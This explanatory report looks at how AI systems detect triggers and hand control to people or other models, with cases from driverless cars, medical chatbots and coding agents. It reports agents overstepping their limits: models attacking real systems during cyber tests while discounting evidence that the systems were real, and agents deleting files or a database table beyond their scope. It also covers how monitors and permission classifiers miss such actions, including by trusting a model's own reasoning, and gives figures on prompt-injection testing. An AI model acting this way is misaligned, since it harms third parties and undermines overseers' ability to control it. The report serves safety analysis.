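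Written instructions to pause worked much less predictably than the external checks. GPT-4o completed 79.2% of the safe scenarios with no instructions about pausing, but only 4.2% after the researchers told it when to pause. It kept asking for approval the user had already given. With the checks instead of the instructions, it completed 91.7%.

The researchers built the hazardous scenarios around the same conditions that the software checked for, so the results show how well it catches named triggers. Of the 144 scenarios, 120 were hazardous, a far higher share than in everyday work. Suppose instead that one action in 100 is hazardous, and that the checks pause 90% of hazardous actions and 8.3% of safe ones, the lowest such rate in the test. Only about one pause in ten would then be justified, and users might start approving them without reading.

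## How well have trigger detectors worked in deployed systems?

Detectors in deployed systems work fairly well on obvious triggers, and much worse on triggers that develop gradually or depend on an unstated rule. A detector may miss a trigger or detect it too late for anyone to act. Even when it detects the trigger in time, the response may be wrong, as when the Waymo car in San Antonio detected the flood and drove in anyway.

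### Tesla's warning for impaired cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over. It relies entirely on cameras, and sun glare, fog or dust can impair them. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to phase out radar, it introduced a degradation detection system that is supposed to identify this impairment and warn the driver.

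In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating four crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the investigation, found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the crashes that NHTSA found by reviewing Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

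A late warning can be almost as bad as no warning. A car at 65 mph covers about 95 feet per second, so a driver alerted two seconds before a collision has roughly 190 feet to look up, understand the problem and brake.

Tesla began developing an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened in November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had received it. In a second report, issued on the same day as the first and under the same title, NHTSA extended its concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

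The detector's sensitivity can't be determined from the nine crashes, because an investigation that starts from crashes will not count the occasions when the system noticed the glare and the driver took over. It may also miss some failures. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

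In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and added six more recent incidents for review. An engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In July the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August.

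One question is why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If drivers overlook a silent yellow message, the car could still crash even if the detector works perfectly. Another is what Tesla has done to reduce false alarms that make its cars brake or slow down, and whether those changes made the system miss more real problems.

NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. A detector that uses the cameras it checks may lose the evidence it needs just when they become unreliable. Glare does not affect radar, so radar would give the detector a second source of evidence.

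### Whether chatbots recognise medical emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 short case descriptions written by clinicians, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

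ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). Those 64 responses covered two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses, about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery, the chatbot never understated the urgency. The error rate across all 192 responses was 17%, so the result depends heavily on which emergencies the testers include.

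The chatbot also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 non-urgent responses (65%). Most of these false alarms would have led only to a routine appointment, and none directed the patient to an emergency department.

In some of the asthma responses, the chatbot gave the wrong advice even though it had identified the warning sign. It described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then reasoned that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure.

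The format of the test also affects the miss rate. Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single-letter answer and ruled out clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. With the original instructions, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of responses to the four emergency cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient would write them and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50%. When the models had to answer the rewritten cases with a single letter, it was 21%.

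Every free-text error recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours". Same-day care may still be too late for someone whose asthma is rapidly getting worse, but recommending it is a much smaller error than telling them they can wait two days. Of the free-text answers, 60% also told the patient what to check or report and gave more urgent advice depending on the result. Because the test allowed only one message, it couldn't show whether that would have worked.

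More recent models still differ considerably in how often they recommend too little urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The chatbots recommended too much urgency in 5–7% of all responses. ChatGPT-5.5 made this error least often too, so caution alone doesn't explain its better results in high-risk cases.

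Like the tests of factual questions, these tests provide little evidence about emergencies that nobody has asked about. For example, Fraile Navarro and colleagues' rewritten cases all end with a question about whether and how soon the patient needs to be seen.

### Suicidal crises

ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to a crisis line. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four. In one case, it appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the description also included normal laboratory results. It also appeared more reliably for people who had not thought of a method than for those who had, even though having thought of one suggests greater risk.

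In that case, the chatbot advised seeing a professional within 24–48 hours whether or not the banner appeared. One part of the system therefore seems to have detected the problem while another missed it. All 14 descriptions involved suicidal thoughts, so they can't show how often the banner appears needlessly.

Recognising the warning signs doesn't guarantee a good response either. *Large language models for late-life depression*, from September 2026, scored recognition and response separately. ChatGPT identified all the warning signs in 48 of 60 relevant responses, but gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30. Gemini's figures were 42 of 60 and 8 of 30, and those for the Chinese chatbot Doubao were 34 of 60 and 4 of 30. These figures don't show exactly how often a chatbot recognised a crisis and then handled it badly, because the two sets of responses differ in size and an incomplete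 response can still be useful.

Many people in crisis do not say so directly. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review published in August 2026, found that chatbots had become much better at responding to young people's explicit statements. But adolescents often use indirect language and reveal things gradually, and some tests still found serious problems. OpenAI also acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, a problem that single-message tests will not reveal.

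One way to handle gradual disclosure is to check the whole conversation. In a trial of the mental-health chatbot Sona, a separate model read each complete transcript and alerted clinicians if it found evidence of a crisis. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports that 172 of 650 participants triggered 284 alerts within 30 days. Most alerts came from a standard questionnaire, but 50 came from conversations.

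Clinicians first tried to contact the person an average of 11.5 minutes after an alert, and eventually reached 73 of the 172 people (42%). But the model read a transcript only after the conversation had ended, and the 11.5 minutes do not include that delay. Someone who mentioned suicide early in an hour-long conversation would have depended on Sona's replies for the rest of the hour.

### Reporting only what is clearly normal

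Some software for reading chest X-rays reports on its own only the images it can confidently classify as normal, and sends the rest to a radiologist. It doesn't have to recognise every disease, because an image with an unfamiliar abnormality still goes to a radiologist as long as the abnormality makes it look less than clearly normal.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 600 are normal and 400 are abnormal. Software reports on the 200 it scores as most likely to be normal, and radiologists read the rest. If one of those 200 is abnormal, the software has missed one abnormal image in 400, a sensitivity of 99.75%. It has also sent radiologists 401 of the 600 normal images, which would be a terrible false-alarm rate for most detectors. But these false alarms add no work, because without the software radiologists would have read all 1,000 images,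 a fifth of which they can now skip.

This arrangement depends on having staff who already handle every case. A hospital can set its software to be very cautious because the cases it passes on go to the normal service, whereas a chatbot company has no staff who could take over most of its conversations. The design also fails if the software classifies a dangerous image as normal with high confidence. The hip X-ray model described earlier was weakest on subtle fractures, so a hospital would need to check the images that only the software reports, and check separately how well it detects subtle disease.

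### Checks on what agents do

Software agents can use a similar arrangement, with people as the fallback. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve each command that might do damage. But a person who sees dozens of requests may stop reading them. Users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, makes most of these decisions.

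Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews all of the agent's proposed actions except those that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits within the project folder, which go ahead automatically. The classifier is given the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something dangerous.

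A fast first check, which blocks when in doubt, flagged 8.5% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. A slower second check reviewed the flagged actions and reduced the false alarms to 0.4%. But it also cleared some dangerous actions that the first check had caught, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

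With only 52 dangerous actions in the test, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may be harder for a classifier to detect too.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the action was dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Making the classifier more sensitive to destructive commands would not correct this mistake.

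The classifier did better on blatant cases. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the classifier did equally well throughout. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful than ordinary users.

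*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher miss rates from a more recent test, which gave three agents tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove outdated experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files as well, and its permission checker approved the deletion.

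| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% | 31% |

These figures, from Yang and colleagues, show that the checkers could barely tell authorised actions from out-of-scope ones. The checkers for Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones, although the difference could be due to chance.

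The main reason was that nobody had told the checkers the limits. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the information the agent had gathered. When the researchers added a sentence stating which files or jobs the agent could touch, the checkers approved only 8–26% of those actions and blocked no more than 3% of the authorised ones. When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 attempts.

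Anthropic had instructed its classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user said otherwise. By that standard, the Claude Code checker should have blocked many of the deletions and let the agent ask whose files it could remove. It is a little unfair, though, to count a miss as a detector's failure when the detector was never given the relevant rule.

Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the Claude Code checker, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model refused to answer every time the second check consulted it, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134. A developer could have presented this as a great improvement by publishing only the miss rate.

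Agents also need protection from the hidden instructions used in prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic review. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks adapted to the current ones might succeed more often.

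### Models that discounted signs of the real world

An agent can also explain away plenty of evidence that it has met a trigger. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. At first Anthropic thought the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. In September, it added a fourth incident and revised its explanation, judging that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

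Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. But when Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same results one at a time, without the rest of the session, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence but did not do so during the task. When Anthropic altered the record to make the signs of a real system clearer, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

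An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and broke into an outside system. It then recognised its mistake and stopped, but this may have been luck, because it stopped in only about 5% of reruns from the same point.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but the company shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise, and the model assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

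Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught these three incidents. The auto-mode classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. That model's actions looked unusually similar to legitimate exercises, which the classifier had instructions not to block.

A different monitor, which reviews sessions afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on a claim in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide an agent's explanations from the auto-mode classifier. But removing the reasoning could make other failures harder to catch. The same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack without that model's own description of the harm.

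Anthropic's classifiers for cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents, but the company does not use them in these tests because they would flag too much legitimate work. Its newer monitors, built to stop models from leaving their test environments, reliably caught this behaviour in trials. Before Anthropic had these monitors, detection could take months. It found the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026, in August, after its first search had missed the relevant records.

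### What developers measure

Anthropic has published the most about misses and false alarms, including examples in which the classifier detected a danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. Delay matters less for a classifier that checks each action before it runs. After a block, Claude Code prompts the agent to find a safer approach, and it stops for human review after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. But in Anthropic's limited reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, the model often tried a similar action again.

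The Sona trial mainly measured what happened after an alert. Its stated outcomes include how quickly clinicians responded and how many people they reached, but not the share of disclosures that the detector missed. Estimating that share would require reading a sample of the conversations that did not trigger an alert. The review *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* also reports that no agreed standards exist for how a generative chatbot should identify a crisis.

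NHTSA has asked Tesla for measurements of all three stages. It asked which poor-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how many correct detections, misses and false alarms Tesla has recorded. It asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. NHTSA also wants to know what the car does before or as FSD switches off, such as braking or slowing down, and what evidence Tesla has that drivers can take over in time.

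## What makes a handoff succeed or fail?

A handoff has six steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. The system must notice the trigger while there is still time to act, then hold a safe state while it waits. It must reach a competent receiver and convey what matters about the situation. The receiver must make the right decision, and someone or something must carry it out. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the handoff succeeds about 74% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 94% of the time.

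Asking for help can therefore be worse than not asking. A car that would choose correctly on its own in 85% of difficult encounters would do worse with a handoff process that works 74% of the time, unless most of the failures left it somewhere harmless, such as a parking space. Poor detectors cause the handoff to fail at the first step, but later steps can fail even when detection works, as happened in Austin on 12 January 2026.

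### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop, according to the NTSB. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

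The Waymo car sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. A fourth human driver passed the bus, in the lane to the Waymo car's right, before a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the driver behind did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and there was no crash.

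The car detected the bus, stopped where the law required and sent a relevant question to an assistant whose job was to answer it. The handoff failed when the assistant answered "No". NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave that answer.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote after questioning seven companies about remote assistance, suggested two possible reasons for the assistant's error, but neither looks likely. The assistant might have lacked a US driver's licence, but Waymo's assistants without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. A slow connection might have delivered out-of-date information, but a message between a car and Waymo's US centres typically takes about 150 milliseconds, and the bus's stop arms were still out after the answer arrived. A simpler possibility is that the assistant saw a single video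 frame in which the flashing lights looked dark, but NTSB has not said what the assistant saw.

The senator's office also asked why the car followed the advice, since every company had claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous instructions. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told the senator that its trucks act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely. Waymo made a similar claim in its reply and gave the example of a car that delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to cross its path.

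That kind of check may not help with a school bus, because driving past looks safe when the way is clear and no child is in the road yet. The human assistant had also given the car information about the signals rather than a path to follow. To reject that information, the car would have had to rely on its own reading of the signals over the one it had just requested.

A wrong "Yes" makes the car wait longer than necessary, while a wrong "No" can endanger a child, so Waymo could have the car accept a "Yes" from one assistant but require two to agree on a "No". If each assistant wrongly answered "No" once in 200 times, and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 40,000. But people looking at the same misleading image will often make the same mistake, so the second assistant should see a longer video or another camera's view. Alternatively, the car could stay put for as long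 as its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever anyone tells it.

The five drivers who passed the bus are a reminder that a person isn't automatically a better judge than the software. But they are an imperfect comparison with the assistant, which had only one question to answer. Some of the drivers may not have noticed the signals, or may have thought the rule didn't apply to their lane.

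Waymo told the senator that it immediately decertifies assistants who make mistakes and requires them to retrain before returning to work. That is reasonable if the assistant was careless, but the next assistant could make the same mistake if the question or the image was misleading.

### Enough people to answer

A competent receiver is no use if nobody is free. Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars and each request takes a remote assistant 30 seconds. The number of assistants it keeps busy depends on how often the cars ask:

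| Each car asks once every | Requests per hour | Assistants kept busy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 500 | about 4 |
| 30 minutes | 2,000 | about 17 |
| 5 minutes | 12,000 | 100 |

The company needs some spare capacity, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. At one request per car every two hours, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 22 seconds with five assistants, 5 seconds with six, and half a second with eight. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length. Eight assistants would therefore seem more than enough on an ordinary day.

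Now suppose something makes every car need help after each five minutes of driving. Eight assistants can answer 16 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about once an hour. It drives for five minutes and then stands still for about 57. At any moment, more than 900 of the cars are waiting.

A milder version of this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for a reply. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

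The cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stationary at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Over the whole period, its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion. Most requests may not have been necessary, since Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

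Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). If 800 cars had each needed 30 seconds of help every five minutes, they would have kept 80 assistants busy, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide. The actual rate of requests isn't public. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders can't work out whether any of them has enough staff.

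A regulator would need to know how many requests leave a car unable to continue until it gets an answer, and how many of those could arrive in the same ten minutes. The total number of requests wouldn't show this either. Waymo told the senator that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers, and those requests need little capacity because a car that has already moved on isn't blocking anyone.

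In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Smith suggested that poor queue management could cause delays beyond those from a staff shortage. Some of the stranded cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so an assistant who answered requests in the order they arrived might release a car that was still blocked.

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had not immediately paused service and cancelled trips because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely. But it could have stopped accepting new trips and let the existing ones finish.

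Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, so that cars there ask for help less often. This is a better solution than hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year, because hundreds of cars ask nearly the same question in a blackout, and an operator can answer it once for the whole region. The method works only if the company recognises what the requests have in common. It would help less after an earthquake, when one car might face rubble and another a broken water main.

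Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such events. She and Koopman both favour extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

The city's attempts to reach Waymo failed in a similar way. The Voice of San Francisco reported that emergency staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times during the blackout, and that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor got through quickly by contacting Waymo's executives, but a fire crew blocked by a car can't do that.

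### Receivers who are out of practice or not paying attention

Drivers using automated features vary widely in how quickly they take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about half a mile in 26 seconds.

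People would probably react faster to an urgent alarm, but they may grab the wheel before they understand the road ahead. If a designer allows just enough time for the average driver, many drivers will have too little. If a trigger appears only a few seconds before a collision, the car has to brake or steer by itself, and a handoff can at most help afterward.

Clinicians have more time but may lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined this at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they began using AI in some procedures, they found at least one in 22.4% of those done without it. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain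 part of the fall.

If using AI erodes specialists' skills, the usual argument for handing them difficult cases is undermined. The software takes the routine cases that keep specialists in practice and passes on the ones that need the most skill. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the same problem in automated industry, where people who no longer run a process lose the skills and attention they need when the automation fails. A hospital could respond by having clinicians read some ordinary cases without AI and tracking how well they do, though this would take back some of the time the software saves.

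People who supervise software agents face a different problem, staying attentive. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. In ordinary work, Claude Code's users approve nearly all of its individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting, according to Hyrax, a software company that analysed Anthropic's figures.

Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests. That may be right, but these figures don't prove it. A developer might reject a safe plan because they prefer another design, and most individual commands are harmless and deserve approval. Plans still have an advantage for human review, because the reviewer sees the purpose of the work and makes one decision instead of fifty.

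How much asking for approval helps depends on how often the person would catch a mistake. Suppose a command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $500 worth of damage, an expected loss of 50 cents. If the user would refuse 13.6% of harmful commands, asking saves about 7 cents. Ten seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour costs about 17 cents, so asking costs more than it saves. If the user would catch 90% of harmful commands, asking saves 45 cents, which is more than it costs. An agent that asks less often could therefore get more protection from each request, if its user then reads the requests properly.

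### When stopping is dangerous

Some systems have no receiver available, so they stop. Stopping can be right in one place and dangerous in another. On East Oltorf Street, the law required the Waymo car to stand still in a traffic lane. In the San Francisco blackout, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), stationary cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

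Smith has argued for four years that J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a fallback state. Without one, a company could call any stop a fallback state, including one in the middle of an intersection. A level 4 car must reach a fallback state without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car that waits for advice in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

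Remote staff can sometimes help a stopped car move somewhere safer. After a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, it stopped in a traffic lane. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 its staff had used it only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph.

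Aurora's approach is for a truck to keep itself safe if nobody replies, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection, but in San Francisco they were still connected and kept waiting for slow answers. A time limit could handle both lost connections and slow answers. If no answer arrived within, say, a minute, the car could cross as it would at a four-way stop if the way was clear, or pull over if it wasn't. A minute may be too long if an ambulance is behind the car, so the limit should depend on what the car is blocking.

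A fallback state can also become unsafe over time. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Waymo paused service in the city in November after several cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams. Stopping before deep water is much better than driving into it, as the car in San Antonio did. But a storm can stop many cars at once, so an operator also has to consider what happens when the whole fleet stops.

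Ending the conversation is a less safe fallback for a chatbot than parking is for a car, because someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts is still in danger after the chat window closes and may take the ending as a rejection. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but directed them not to use it if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

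A safer fallback for a chatbot is to continue in a more limited way. It could stop helping with the original task, ask whether the user is safe now, give the number of a crisis line and keep responding while they decide whether to call. If the chatbot only displays a number, the user still has to call, wait for an answer and explain everything again. With the user's permission, the chatbot could pass a short summary to the counsellor. The counsellor also needs a way to reach the user. Even in the Sona trial, where clinicians received the alerts directly, they reached only 42% of the people concerned.

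An agent can do harm by stopping between two steps that belong together. Suppose it is moving a traveller to a later flight and notices, after cancelling the old ticket, that the new fare is higher than expected. If it pauses to ask, the traveller has no seat and the later flight may sell out. It should have checked the fare, reserved the new seat if the airline allowed it, and asked for approval before cancelling anything.

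### Rollback and approval before the irreversible step

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. Databases do this with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent is moving $100 between two accounts in the same database and stops after subtracting it from the first, the database can discard that change, so stopping partway is a safe fallback.

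Undoing an agent's actions becomes harder when it works with several organisations, because restoring a database doesn't unsend an email or reverse a bank transfer. The agent may be able to compensate, for example by requesting a refund for a cancelled flight, but this may cost money and may not undo every effect, since the passenger could still miss a wedding.

Rollback also depends on preparation. The law professor whose notes Claude deleted got them back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions. An agent could provide the same protection by copying files before changing them, or by moving them to a holding folder instead of deleting them. It would also need to confirm that the copy was complete and separate from the original, since the agent in the August 2026 backup deletion confused the two.

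Some developers limit the damage an agent can do by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents it from changing anything outside. Anthropic describes this as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone has to configure access for each new capability. An agent that works only on a copy of a project can proceed without asking anyone, because its mistakes don't affect the original. The user's one important decision is then whether to apply the finished changes to the original.

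An agent needs approval before it takes a step that nobody can undo. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that it state the consequences and ask for explicit approval of that particular action. They also recommend that the operator's policy, not the model's reading of the request, determine which actions count as high-impact. A model that has misunderstood a request may also misjudge how serious the action is. In a failure they cite from Microsoft's AI Red Team, an agent deleted a whole database table after a user asked it to "get rid of" one record.

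The wording of the request affects whether the person can make a good decision. If a user tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus", Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the agent to state what is missing (which Sarah, the amount and the reason) and what it will do once it has those details. Just saying that it needs more information isn't much help. For a deletion, the request could show the full location, the number of files and whether a backup exists. A user who expected to remove one temporary folder might then notice that the agent was about to delete 48,000 files.

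If the agent is only unsure about the current state of a system, it may not need a person. Under the same framework, it runs one limited check, continues if that resolves the uncertainty, and hands over if it doesn't. This keeps it from guessing or checking endlessly. The agent also records what was missing and what it did next, which would help developers find out whether its pauses were justified.

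Developers may be discouraging these pauses through the tests they use. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that some tests of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to continue and to one that leaks a user's credit card. An agent that guesses a missing detail correctly gets full marks. Training an agent to score well on such tests would teach it to guess.

### Passing the request to another model

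A system can also hand over to another model, which avoids waiting for a person. Anthropic built this into Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, to guard against misuse. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the skills that make the model useful in areas such as cybersecurity and biology could also help people build cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

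Classifiers check every request. If they block one, Claude reruns it on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, in the same conversation. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by Constellation Research, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back.

This handoff is structured like one for a capability gap, but it has a different purpose. Fable 5 may be able to answer the blocked request, and Anthropic chose a weaker model to receive it because that ability is the source of the danger. When the weakness is a lack of competence, the receiving model would have to be *better* at handling the situation. Sending a message about a possible stroke to a weaker general model would usually make the answer worse, but a model that had performed well on emergencies mentioned in passing might be a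 good choice.

Rerouting makes false alarms less harmful. A biology student whose harmless question goes to Opus will usually still get a helpful answer, whereas a driverless car that stops for no reason may block a street. The developer can therefore set the detector to catch more triggers, accepting more false alarms than would be tolerable if every alarm ended in a refusal.

For people whose work resembles the trigger, the safeguard still works much like a ban on a whole field. Anthropic warns users to expect frequent fallbacks in cybersecurity and does not recommend Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research or drug development.

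The user also needs to know that a handoff has happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic initially had a separate policy of covertly limiting Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, but withdrew it after a backlash. Someone who receives a weaker answer without a notice may blame their own question or trust the answer too much. They also can't report a false alarm they don't know about.

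## Does a good overall safety record justify leaving a known gap open?

A good overall safety record is a strong reason not to take a whole fleet off the road for hours at a time, but it does little to justify refusing a restriction with only minor drawbacks. Waymo and Austin's school district argued mainly about the hours-long pause.

### What Austin asked for

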